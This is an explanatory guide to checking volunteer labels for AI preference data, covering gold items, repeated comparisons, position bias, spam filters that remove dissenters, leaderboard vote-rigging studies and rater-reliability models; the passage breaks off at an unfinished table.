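Demographic answers can identify a volunteer when they are combined. Three gender options, six age bands, five education levels and thirteen regions make 1,170 combinations, more than the 1,000 volunteers in the invented project. Many volunteers would be the only person with their combination of answers. The project can keep the answers in a separate, restricted file and publish only totals for large groups.

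The invented project may not need to ask every volunteer their gender. It could survey all fifty enthusiasts, who supply half of the labels, and a random 250 of the other 950 volunteers. If everyone surveyed replied, the project would know the share of labels that came from men to within about 2 percentage points, and 700 people would not have to give their gender. Some people will not reply, but the project could at least use the IDs to check whether they labelled more or less than the people who did. It would still need an answer from each person whose labels it wanted to reweight.

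## Building quality checks into the labelling task

A volunteer's age, country and motive don't show whether that person read the two answers. Citizen science projects check by mixing tests into the stream of tasks. A well-documented example is Space Warps, whose volunteers look for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or groups of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them into arcs or multiple images. In the project's first search, about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications of about 430,000 images in eight months (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015, *Space Warps*). Only about one image in 5,000 was likely to contain a lens, and few volunteers knew what one looked like, so the project had to teach people while testing them.

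### Items that teach and test

Space Warps mixes training images with the real ones. Some training images contain a simulated lens, which the researchers made by adding arcs to real survey images. Others are survey images in which experts had found no lens. Volunteers learn that an image was a training image only after classifying it, when a pop-up message gives the result.

In the first search, two in five of a new volunteer's images were training images, and the rate fell in steps to one in ten. *Survey of gravitationally lensed objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)* (Sonnenfeld, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes a later search in which the rate started at one in three for the first 15 images, dropped to one in five for the next 25 and then stayed at one in ten. The rate never fell to zero in either search, because training images also keep people alert. A volunteer who sees hundreds of empty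 images in a row may start rejecting everything.

Frequent simulated lenses could lead volunteers to expect real ones to be common, so Marshall and colleagues displayed the current frequency of simulations on the screen and kept reminding people that lenses are rare. Sonnenfeld and colleagues included simulations with arcs that were often too faint for anyone to see, so they congratulated volunteers who found a simulated lens but sent no message to those who missed one, to avoid discouraging them. They also chose lens-free training images that looked like lenses, since telling the two apart is the hardest part of the task.

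A preference project can include gold items, which are comparisons whose right answer it already knows. To make one, it could take an answer that someone has checked, change one fact, such as the year of a treaty, and show raters the two versions side by side. Length and tone stay the same, and nothing marks the pair as a test. If raters get feedback on their choice, the item also helps train them.

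Training items use up volunteers' effort. In the invented project, on the one-in-three schedule, each of the fifty enthusiasts would see about 56 training items among 500 comparisons, and each of the other 950 volunteers would see about 7 among 26. Training items would make up roughly 19% of all 50,000 comparisons because most people would leave before the rate fell to one in ten. Seven items are also too few to measure accuracy well. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the estimate would typically be off by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 5 after 56 items.

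### From a rater's record to a probability

The Space Warps Analysis Pipeline (SWAP) keeps two numbers for each volunteer: the share of simulated lenses they marked and the share of lens-free training images they correctly left unmarked. These two numbers determine a 2×2 confusion matrix. For a factual comparison between answer A (shown on the left) and answer B (shown on the right), the matrix might look like this.

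| | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rater chooses A | 80% | 30% |
| Rater chooses B | 20% | 70% |

Suppose nobody has yet voted on a comparison, so the chance that A is right is 0.5, and this rater chooses A. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

P(A is right) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

Before the next rater votes, the probability that A is the right answer is 0.73 instead of 0.5. If that rater has the same record and also chooses A, the probability rises to 0.88, and a third such vote raises it to 0.95. If the first rater had chosen B, the probability would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.22. A vote for B moves the estimate further because this rater slightly favours the left-hand answer, which here is A, and chooses the left 55% of the time when each side is right equally often.

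SWAP starts new volunteers at 50% in every cell of their confusion matrix, so their first votes change nothing. It also pulls early scores towards 50%. The usual formula adds one success and one failure to the record, so four correct answers out of four count as 83%. SWAP reverses the votes of a volunteer who is always wrong, which makes them as useful as one who is always right.

The records made a large difference in the first search. SWAP found about 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues instead assigned every volunteer the same fixed accuracy, which amounts to simple voting, the share of lenses found never reached 80% in the first stage or 60% in a harder second stage. Other methods estimate reliability from the pattern of agreement between raters, without gold items.

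SWAP assumes that a volunteer is equally accurate on every image and that different volunteers make their mistakes independently. Neither assumption holds exactly; for example, volunteers could read other people's comments on an image before classifying it. Assuming independence is riskier for factual comparisons, because many people can believe the same false thing. If three raters with the record above all believe the same wrong dose of a painkiller, their votes raise the estimated probability that the wrong answer is right to 0.95, partly because they scored well on questions about treaties.

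Easy gold items also make raters look better than they are. *SPACE WARPS* (More, Verma and colleagues, 2015) checked the first search against real lenses already known to astronomers and found that volunteers had recovered about 65% of them, well below the figure for simulations. Using only the classifications of expert volunteers would have raised this to 80%, with more false alarms. In the later search, about 90% of the easy simulated lenses ended up with a probability above one half of being a lens, but only a third of the hard ones did. A preference project should therefore include subtle errors, such as a wrong date, as well as glaring ones, such as an answer in the wrong language, and score raters separately on each.

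### When an item needs no more labels

SWAP combines several people's classifications of each image and stops showing the image when more classifications would be unlikely to change the result. In the first search, every image started with a probability of 0.0002 of containing a lens. The project retired an image if its probability fell below one in ten million and made it a candidate for the second stage if its probability rose above 0.95.

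If every volunteer is right 75% of the time on images with and without lenses, each vote multiplies or divides the odds of a lens by three. Seven rejections in a row would then retire an image, and eleven votes in favour would make it a candidate. In practice, images needed around ten classifications. Sonnenfeld and colleagues retired images at a less extreme probability, one in 100,000, but only after at least four classifications. They also retired every image after 30 classifications, whatever its probability, which kept ambiguous images from taking up volunteers' effort indefinitely.

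For factual comparisons, a project could stop collecting votes when the probability that answer A is right rises above 0.95 or falls below 0.05. It would still need a minimum number of votes, so that two or three people with the same misconception can't decide the result. It would also need a maximum, after which the item goes to someone who can look up the answer.

Stopping whenever the first three labels agree would damage value-laden data, where the size of the minority is part of the result. If people split 70 to 30 on a comparison, this rule would record it as unanimous 37% of the time, and in about 3% of cases all three labels would favour the minority's answer. It is safer to fix the number of labels before collecting any. In Community Alignment, a dataset from paid raters in five countries, Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people label each of 2,582 prompts, while PRISM has one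 person per prompt. Ten labels give a rough estimate of a 70:30 split, with a standard error of about 14 points, and 100 labels reduce this to about 5.

### Why gold items mislead on questions of value

Suppose a project makes gold items from comments on poems and always marks the warm comment as correct. A volunteer who sincerely prefers blunt criticism chooses the warm comment only two times in ten. SWAP would treat her as usually wrong and count her votes as evidence for the opposite of what she thinks. Her next vote for a blunt comment would lower the probability that it is the better one from 0.5 to 0.2.

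Feedback could do damage even earlier. After several messages saying she had chosen wrongly, a rater might start choosing warm comments, and the project would record agreement that it had taught her. Such feedback is acceptable when raters are there to apply a published standard, because the messages explain that standard, but it spoils labels that are meant to show what people prefer.

Gold items can still test attention in a project about values, as long as no sincere preference could explain a failure. For example, one answer might address a different question. Zhang and colleagues told raters to follow only their own opinion, but still used a training phase and attention tests, and had people audit the written reasons raters gave for their choices.

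### Asking the same person twice

For value-laden comparisons, a project can have people label the same pair twice to check whether their choices are consistent, without deciding which choice is right. Unlike a single round of labels, repeats also show whether a 60:40 split comes from people who are all torn or from two groups with firm preferences. If everyone is torn and picks the more popular option 60% of the time, only 52% will make the same choice again, whereas everyone with a firm preference will.

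Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues apply this idea to existing data in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on. In PRISM, where people scored replies on a 100-point scale, the researchers found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored nearly the same material twice. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of those pairs (19.9%). In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the gap was at least as large in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%).

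Neither percentage cleanly measures how often people change their minds. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same reply as well as the same prompt, and people can reasonably give different replies different scores. A much wider pool of PRISM pairs gives about 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs one includes. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and four differed in ways that should affect the rating. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other prompt in the pair asked what personal details the school keeps. On the three pairs that made the same request in different words, 29% of ratings were still more than 15 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

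Ghafouri and colleagues then took the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and sorted them into four types.

| Type of response | Meaning | One person's scores for the same reply | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
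| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The person misunderstands the task or doesn't read the reply | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training and preserve differences |

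These counts don't show how common each type is among ordinary labels, because every case was already inconsistent. The sorting also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about each exchange. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that all 18 generic exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. A slip of the slider could also produce a 10, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks.

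Keeping only the consistent raters can change the labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random error, the two halves should give similar averages.

But this analysis measured consistency without repeated items. It grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme and across random sets of prompts. A person who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme will also have varied ratings and may count as inconsistent. The 13-point gap could therefore come partly from people who make finer distinctions, and removing them would leave raters who are stricter but not necessarily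 more reliable.

The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. An appendix describes repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking their majority verdict. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when the raters came only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half, but the appendix doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. With only five raters, the verdict changes easily on prompts where opinion is almost evenly split. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering would improve one.

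Age, education, politics and other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency among PluriHarms raters, so a volunteer project can't use such traits to screen out inconsistent people in advance. It has to show raters some items more than once and check whether their answers match.

### How many repeats a project can afford

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5–8% of each person's items be repeats, preferably shown in a later session and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that judging an individual takes 15–20 repeats. At those rates, a person has to label about 190–400 items. In the invented project, only the fifty enthusiasts would label enough. The other 950 volunteers would each see one or two repeats, too few to judge them individually, but their combined repeats would show which prompts or topics get unstable answers.

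Even repeating 20 questions can't reliably separate a mild preference from carelessness. A person who prefers A three times out of four will give the same answer both times only 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who clicks at random. With 20 repeats, chance alone moves the result by about 11 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a 75% lean can be a real but weak preference worth training on. Low consistency is therefore a better reason to review the question than to discard the person's labels, which needs stronger evidence.

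Consistent labels don't prove that a rater understands the criteria as the project intended. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" will pass every check that repeats an earlier comparison. Written reasons can reveal this kind of misunderstanding, and Community Alignment includes them for 44% of its comparisons. A volunteer project could occasionally invite raters to explain a choice in a sentence, which would avoid slowing down every vote.

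### Answer order and the option not to choose

Some volunteers click the left-hand answer out of habit. Suppose 20% of clicks go to the left regardless of content, while careful readers prefer A 70% of the time. A then gets 76% of the votes if it always appears on the left and 56% if it always appears on the right. Randomising the position for each volunteer brings the average to 66%. This removes the bias towards either answer, but the habitual clicks still shrink the score gap, measured in log-odds, from 0.85 to 0.66. The project should also store the position with each label so that it can measure the habit.

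Repeated comparisons are more informative if the two answers swap sides the second time. A person with a firm preference picks the same answer again. A random clicker does so half the time, and someone who always clicks left never does. Without the swap, the person who always clicks left would look perfectly consistent.

Forcing raters to choose creates labels from people who have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. Volunteer sites should make "about equally good" a separate option, because a rater may understand both answers and like them equally. Frequent use of "cannot judge" suggests that the question is unclear or needs specialist knowledge.

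The project then has to decide how to use "about equally good" and "cannot judge" responses in training. Suppose 95 out of 100 people see no difference between two answers, four prefer A and one prefers B. Dropping the 95 leaves a 4:1 majority and a score gap of 1.39, so the reward model learns a strong preference that almost nobody has. Counting each of the 95 as half a vote for each answer gives a split of 51.5 to 48.5 and a gap of 0.06. Half-votes are reasonable for "about equally good" but not for "cannot judge", because people who choose the latter haven't said that the answers are equal. The project should leave "cannot judge" responses out of the comparison but keep a count of them.

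### Changes during a session

A volunteer may also label differently after an hour than at the start. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (September 2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out a way to audit labels for changes in raters' condition as they work. They suspect that strain, such as long exposure to distressing material, makes raters favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support, but they have no data on this yet. Their planned pilot would measure the replies of three versions of a language model and would not observe any human raters.

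Their hypothetical example shows why the possibility is worth checking. If 20% of labels came from strained raters, and strain raised the preference for such replies by 15 percentage points, the overall preference would rise by 3 points. An even split would become 53 to 47, adding about 0.12 to the score gap. Collecting more labels would not reduce this shift.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on paid workers, who may have to continue when distressed. Volunteers can stop, and the keenest probably stay longest, so a project should compare each volunteer's early labels with their own later ones, as with the old Arena votes. It should also show items in random order so that difficult topics don't cluster at the end. If a volunteer starts picking the left-hand reply more often and spending less time reading, they are probably tired and the site can suggest a break. A growing preference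 for reassuring replies would be harder to interpret, since the volunteer may have changed their mind after reading more examples.

### Showing answers that differ on the value in question

All these checks can succeed and still miss a preference if the project never shows people an answer they would have chosen. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both answers on the screen are secular, nobody's vote can reveal this difference. Someone who wanted the religious reply may choose by length or at random, and a repeat test might then wrongly suggest that she has no preference.

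Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four replies to everyday prompts, including some selected to express different values. The researchers used two dimensions from international values surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security (which the surveys call "survival" values) to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The English replies of 21 language models clustered around secular and self-expression values, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

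Asking one model for several replies doesn't solve this, because the replies tend to express the same values. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply and 30% contained one that emphasised security. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help. When they instead asked a model to write all four replies together and told it that the replies should "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one type of reply makes another of the same type less likely.

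They also tested whether a wider choice of replies helped models learn. An AI judge picked the replies to PRISM prompts that were closest to a given value, and they trained models on those choices. Models trained on choices between independently drawn replies expressed the value better than the original models only about half the time, no better than chance. When the replies were deliberately varied, the trained models did better than the originals in around 70–90% of comparisons. The same AI judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the choice of replies can limit learning, but not how well the method works with human labels.

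Community Alignment uses this approach for the opening prompt of each conversation, where raters see three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model. The full dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. Varied replies should produce more disagreement than near-copies, so lower agreement in a project that uses them doesn't necessarily mean worse labelling.

The method leaves the choice of diverse values to the model, and 40% of the sets still contained no traditional reply. A team studying a particular question, such as how chatbots should talk about grief, can instead list the positions it wants to compare and check that each one appears. It should also match the replies for length, accuracy and writing quality. If the religious reply is twice as long as the secular one, a vote for it could come from a religious person or from someone who likes long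 answers.

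## Removing spam without removing dissent

A project can use test items and repeated comparisons to decide which raters' labels to leave out. The obvious candidates are spammers, who label without judging the content. Some click at random, while others always give the same answer, such as "about equally good", or always pick the same side of the screen. Malicious raters vote for a particular model or cause regardless of what the answers contain. Scripts can automate any of this.

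Researchers disagree about what typical spam looks like. Some expect random answers from raters who skip the instructions, while others expect repeated patterns from raters who want to finish quickly and get paid (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025, *Balancing Quality and Variation*). Volunteers are unpaid and can leave when they get bored, but points and leaderboards can recreate the incentive to rush.

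| Kind of spam | Why an unpaid person might do it | Evidence that doesn't depend on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicks | To reveal the models' names, or because a teacher expects a vote | Votes too fast for reading, failed easy factual items |
| One fixed answer | To collect points for finished tasks | The same answer to very different prompts |
| Always the same side | To get back to a chat that the comparison interrupted | A share of left-hand clicks far from half |
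| Malicious votes | To profit from a model's rank or promote a cause | Sudden bursts of votes, linked accounts |
| Automated votes | Any of these reasons, on a larger scale | Speed or volume that no person could manage |

Curiosity and side-clicking are probably the commonest problems on a site with no points, though there is little direct evidence. One piece comes from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons, so people who had come to chat were asked to vote. Their votes favoured the left-hand answer. Arena kept the votes and added a term for this lean to its Bradley-Terry model, which in simplified form becomes

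P(left preferred) = σ(r_left − r_right + b),

where b absorbs the lean. This treats side-clicking as a bias to estimate, so nobody has to be removed. It is only a partial cure. In the earlier example, where a fifth of clicks went to the left regardless of content, the extra term raises the score gap only from 0.66 to about 0.70, still short of the 0.85 that careful readers alone would give.

### What three common filters removed

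Many projects score each rater from the labels alone and drop the lowest scorers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three such scores on two datasets in which spammers were already marked. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other dataset was a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site for small paid tasks, answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale. Forty of these workers had been marked as spammers.

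The first score comes from MACE, a latent rater model. It assumes that every item has one true answer, which a rater gives with probability θ. The rest of the time the rater spams, drawing an answer at random from their own fixed distribution. MACE jointly estimates the true answers and each rater's θ and spam distribution, and the filter removes the raters with the lowest θ.

CrowdTruth scores each rater by multiplying their agreement with other individual raters by their agreement with the group's combined answer. Disagreement on ambiguous items lowers a rater's score less. The third score is a rater's average Cohen's kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, with everyone else. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues compared removing raters by each of the three scores with removing them at random.

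A filter has to beat removing nobody, which correctly classifies 104 of the 123 DICES raters (85%) and 167 of the 207 MTurk workers (81%). It does so only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On DICES, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters. Their accuracy was highest when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4%, about two to five people, which left most of the 19 spammers in the data. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. On the MTurk survey, no filter did better at any cut-off, so at least half of the people removed were always genuine.

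The filters also changed the distribution of the remaining labels. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers most, while MACE and kappa reduced it less. On the MTurk survey, average answers stayed close to those of the genuine raters until a filter had removed about 5% of people, then drifted. On DICES, CrowdTruth's averages drifted sooner. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues therefore advise removing fewer than 5% of raters when a filter uses only labels.

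Most of the marked spammers labeled much like everyone else. The few who stood out, most clearly on DICES, gave nearly the same answer every time, so they were less random than genuine raters. To see why the filters struggled, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues added artificial spammers. All three filters worked well on spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa did worse than removing nobody. MACE caught all of them on DICES but failed on the MTurk survey, because most questions there had the same most common answer and a person who always gave it looked perfectly competent.

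Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only these two. Both are small, and both come from paid raters who scored single items instead of comparing answers. Some of the marks may be wrong, since they depend on other people's checks. The spam rates of 15% and 19% are therefore little evidence of how common spam is among volunteers. The weakness of agreement scores should apply to volunteers too, because it follows from how the scores work.

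### Why agreement catches the wrong people

Suppose 70% of sincere volunteers always prefer warm comments on poems, 30% always prefer blunt ones, and the warm comments are longer. The project also has factual comparisons, where both groups pick the right answer 90% of the time and the longer answer is right half the time. The table shows how often four kinds of rater would agree with a randomly chosen sincere volunteer.

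| Rater | Poems only | Half poems, half facts | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, prefers warm comments | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Sincere, prefers blunt comments | 30% | 56% | 82% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If raters judged only poems, a filter that removes those who agree least with the others would remove the sincere minority first and the random clickers next. The person who always picks the longer answer would score as well as anyone. Mixing in factual items puts random clickers at the bottom, but that person still scores above the sincere minority. Agreement on factual items alone, shown in the facts-only column, separates both kinds of spammer from both kinds of sincere rater. If a project uses agreement at all, it should calculate it only on factual items.

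Correcting agreement scores for chance doesn't stop a filter from removing dissenters before spammers. A rater who always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero with everyone whose answers vary, while a sincere rater who usually disagrees with the majority has a negative kappa and is removed first.

Randomising which answer appears on the left helps a little in detecting spam. A volunteer who always clicks left then agrees with others about half the time, like a random clicker, and the record of positions shows the habit. Spammers who follow a rule based on content, such as always choosing the longer answer, are harder to spot because sincere volunteers may like long answers too.

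### Dropping anonymous volunteers

A project might instead drop everyone who hasn't registered, on the theory that committed people are more careful. Varela-Jaramillo, Winkelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images*, tested this on a Zooniverse project. Almost 14,000 volunteers made 1.4 million classifications, about 15% of them without logging in. Experts checked 4,345 of the images. Dropping the anonymous volunteers reduced accuracy on images that contained iguanas by 9% in the first phase and 2% in the second, and didn't change it in the third.

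Varela-Jaramillo and colleagues attribute the loss to having fewer classifications. That explanation fits the third phase, where each image had 30 classifications instead of 20. But the test was also biased towards keeping everyone. The project counted an iguana as present when at least five volunteers reported one. If the researchers kept that threshold after filtering, deleting votes could only lower the number of iguanas found, no matter who had cast them. Deleting an equal number of registered volunteers' votes at random would have been a useful comparison. The result does show that the anonymous labels were useful. One anonymous volunteer classified 11,606 images.

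The five-person threshold protected minority answers. It matched the experts on 97–98% of images in each phase, compared with 93–97% for a majority vote. Varela-Jaramillo and colleagues suspect that on difficult images a few skilled volunteers saw iguanas that most people missed. If so, an agreement filter could have lowered those volunteers' scores for correct answers.

Preference projects can do less of this kind of filtering because many comparisons have only one label, so removing the rater also removes the comparison. If anonymous visitors ask different questions from registered ones, filtering them out could remove whole topics from the training data.

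### Coordinated votes on public sites

Public comparison sites must also guard against people who read carefully but vote dishonestly, because a high rank is valuable to the company behind a model. Several studies since 2025 have used recorded votes and simulations to estimate how many votes it would take to change a ranking, without altering the live rankings.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) drew on 1.7 million Arena votes. Fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes were enough to move a model one place, and moves of up to four places rarely took more than 5,000. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), 20,000 added votes raised the chosen models by about six places on average. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues found that under 2% of the votes in a smaller public set of about 100,000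 could shift a model two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a similar shift among the more than 5 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard could take up to about 100,000.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that deleting two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. They had searched for the most influential votes, and deleting two at random would almost never change the leader. Rankings are this sensitive partly because neighbouring models have nearly equal scores. The leader can change this way even when every vote is honest, and a spam filter deletes far more than two votes.

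Scattered dishonest votes do less damage to a reward model than to a ranking, which they can flip. If a 60:40 split gains 2% more votes, all for the leading answer, the score gap rises only from 0.41 to 0.44. Dishonest votes concentrated on one topic are more dangerous, because that topic may have few honest votes to outweigh them.

In January 2025 Arena's operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. They already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and they were adding logins and tests to tell people from scripts. According to Arena's *FAQ*, people may vote as often as they like, but only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the rankings. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. The changelog records no removal of manipulated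 votes between late April and late October 2026, but it mainly covers new models and changes of method, so Arena may have removed some without recording it there.

Outsiders can't easily check whether spam filtering also removes dissent. In its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish every vote behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Its current policy commits it to releasing "a fraction of the data".

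Some defences have drawbacks for honest voters. Requiring a login makes fake accounts more expensive, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns that people may behave differently when they are not anonymous. The same study proposes a statistical test that flags voters whose choices between models differ too much from the usual pattern. At the study's setting, the test would wrongly flag up to 1% of voters with perfectly typical tastes, and probably more of those with unusual ones. It also missed simulated attackers who took care to look typical. Agreement filters have the same weakness. A flag from this test would be a poor reason to delete somebody's votes without other evidence.

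Coordination alone doesn't prove dishonesty. If a disability group asks its members to vote, and they read the answers and say what they think, their labels are sincere. The group may be overrepresented in the sample, but the project can correct this composition bias by weighting.

### A filtering procedure

For a volunteer project, these findings suggest the following order of work.

1. **Write down the rule first.** The team should fix its filters and cut-offs before it sees how they affect the reward model. Otherwise it can keep adjusting them until it gets a result it likes.

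2. **Start with evidence other than disagreement.** Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues recommend timing data and test questions with known answers. Duplicate submissions and fixed patterns are useful too. If sides are random, a sincere rater has about a one in a million chance of choosing the left-hand answer 20 times running. Ten times running is weak evidence, because among 1,000 volunteers about one would do it by chance. Changing one's mind on a repeated comparison is also weak evidence, since people with mild preferences do it often.

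3. **Use easy factual items.** Suppose the project flags anyone who gets five or fewer right out of ten. This catches about 62% of random clickers and only 0.2% of people who are right 90% of the time. But if the questions are hard enough that a sincere volunteer is right only 70% of the time, it flags 15% of such volunteers.

4. **Ask for two kinds of evidence.** A very fast vote may come from someone who saw at once that an answer was in the wrong language. A person who votes fast and also fails easy items is a much stronger case. The project can keep doubtful raters and give their labels less weight.

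5. **Remove few people and few labels.** In the invented project, 2–4% of the volunteers is 20 to 40 people. If they are all casual visitors, the project loses 1–2% of its labels. If they are all enthusiasts, it loses 20–40%. It therefore needs a limit on both, and someone should look at an enthusiast's record by hand before deleting 500 labels. Proven bots are an exception, because there is no sincere opinion to protect.

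6. **Compare groups before and after.** Women are 200 of the 1,000 volunteers, so about six of any 30 people removed should be women. If 12 are, chance is an unlikely explanation (under 1%), and the team should find out which check flagged them. Groups too small for such a test need a reading of individual cases.

7. **Compare the spread of labels.** Suppose a comparison splits 70 to 30 and the filter removes ten people, eight of them from the minority. The split becomes 68 to 22, and the score gap grows from 0.85 to 1.13 before any training has taken place. Some change is legitimate, because random clicks pull every split towards even. If ten of 100 voters click at random and the rest divide 70 to 30, removing the ten should raise the majority's share from 68% to 70%. Removing the same number of people at random gives a baseline for judging larger changes.

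8. **Keep what was removed.** The project should mark the labels as excluded, record the reason and store them with the same privacy protections as the rest. It can then restore them if a check turns out to be faulty, and train a second reward model with them included to see what the filter changed. Other researchers need such records too. When Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues asked for unfiltered data, they found that the spammers' answers had often been lost.

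## Estimating how reliable each rater is

A project can keep every rater's labels and estimate how far to trust each rater, instead of dropping some raters entirely. Latent rater models such as MACE make this estimate from the labels alone, without gold items.

### Working out answers and error rates together

Many of these models descend from one that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for combining doctors' assessments of patients. Neither the right answers nor the raters' error rates are known at the start, and each is needed to estimate the other. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with a rough guess at the answers, uses it to estimate how often each rater makes mistakes, then uses those error rates to work out the most probable answers, and repeats the last two steps.

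1. Take the majority's answer to each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers, and fill in a confusion matrix for that rater.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer to each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose step 2 finds that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. On a new comparison the first rater chooses A and the other two choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, then

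P(A is right) = (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.180 = 80%.

A majority vote would have picked B. The calculation is equivalent to weighting each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. The 90% rater's vote has a weight of 2.20 and a 60% rater's has 0.41, so it would take six 60% raters to outvote the 90% rater.

In the next round, the comparison counts as 0.8 of an item whose answer is A and 0.2 of an item whose answer is B. The first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct label, and the other two for 0.2 each. Each round's estimates fit the labels at least as well as the previous round's, but the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

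Estimated error rates are unstable when a volunteer has labelled only a few items. Someone who has labelled two and matched both provisional answers would count as perfect. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) handles this much as Space Warps did, by adding imaginary labels to each volunteer's record. If seven right answers and three wrong ones are added, two correct labels bring the volunteer to 9 out of 12, or 75%. After 200 real labels, the ten imaginary ones have little effect. On Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, where volunteers looked for exploding stars, the method far outperformed established ways of combining their votes. A second version lets each volunteer's error rates change over time, which would suit people who learn or tire.

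These reliability estimates depend on several people labelling the same item. *Galaxy Zoo* (Dickinson, Adams and colleagues, 2022) estimated the skill of 20,999 volunteers who marked bright clumps of young stars in galaxies, along with the positions of the clumps. About 20 people inspected each image. Many preference projects collect only one label per comparison. Dawid and Skene's model can't estimate reliability from such data because there are no other labels of the same comparison to check each one against.

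### Reliability when people compare answers

A Bradley-Terry model can get round part of this problem, because it links comparisons that share an answer. If A beat B and B beat C, a vote for C over A looks doubtful even if nobody else compared that pair. Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, adds a reliability η for each rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = η σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) σ(r_B − r_A).

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 follows the model with the preferences reversed.

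Later models put the reliability inside the logistic curve:

P(rater s prefers A to B) = σ(β_s (r_A − r_B)).

This is the Boltzmann-rational model. At β = 1 the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, at β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at β = −1 the rater tends to choose the worse answer. The two forms describe different weaknesses, as the table shows for raters who look equally reliable at a gap of 2.

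| Score gap | Chance a fully reliable rater picks the better answer | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Boltzmann, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
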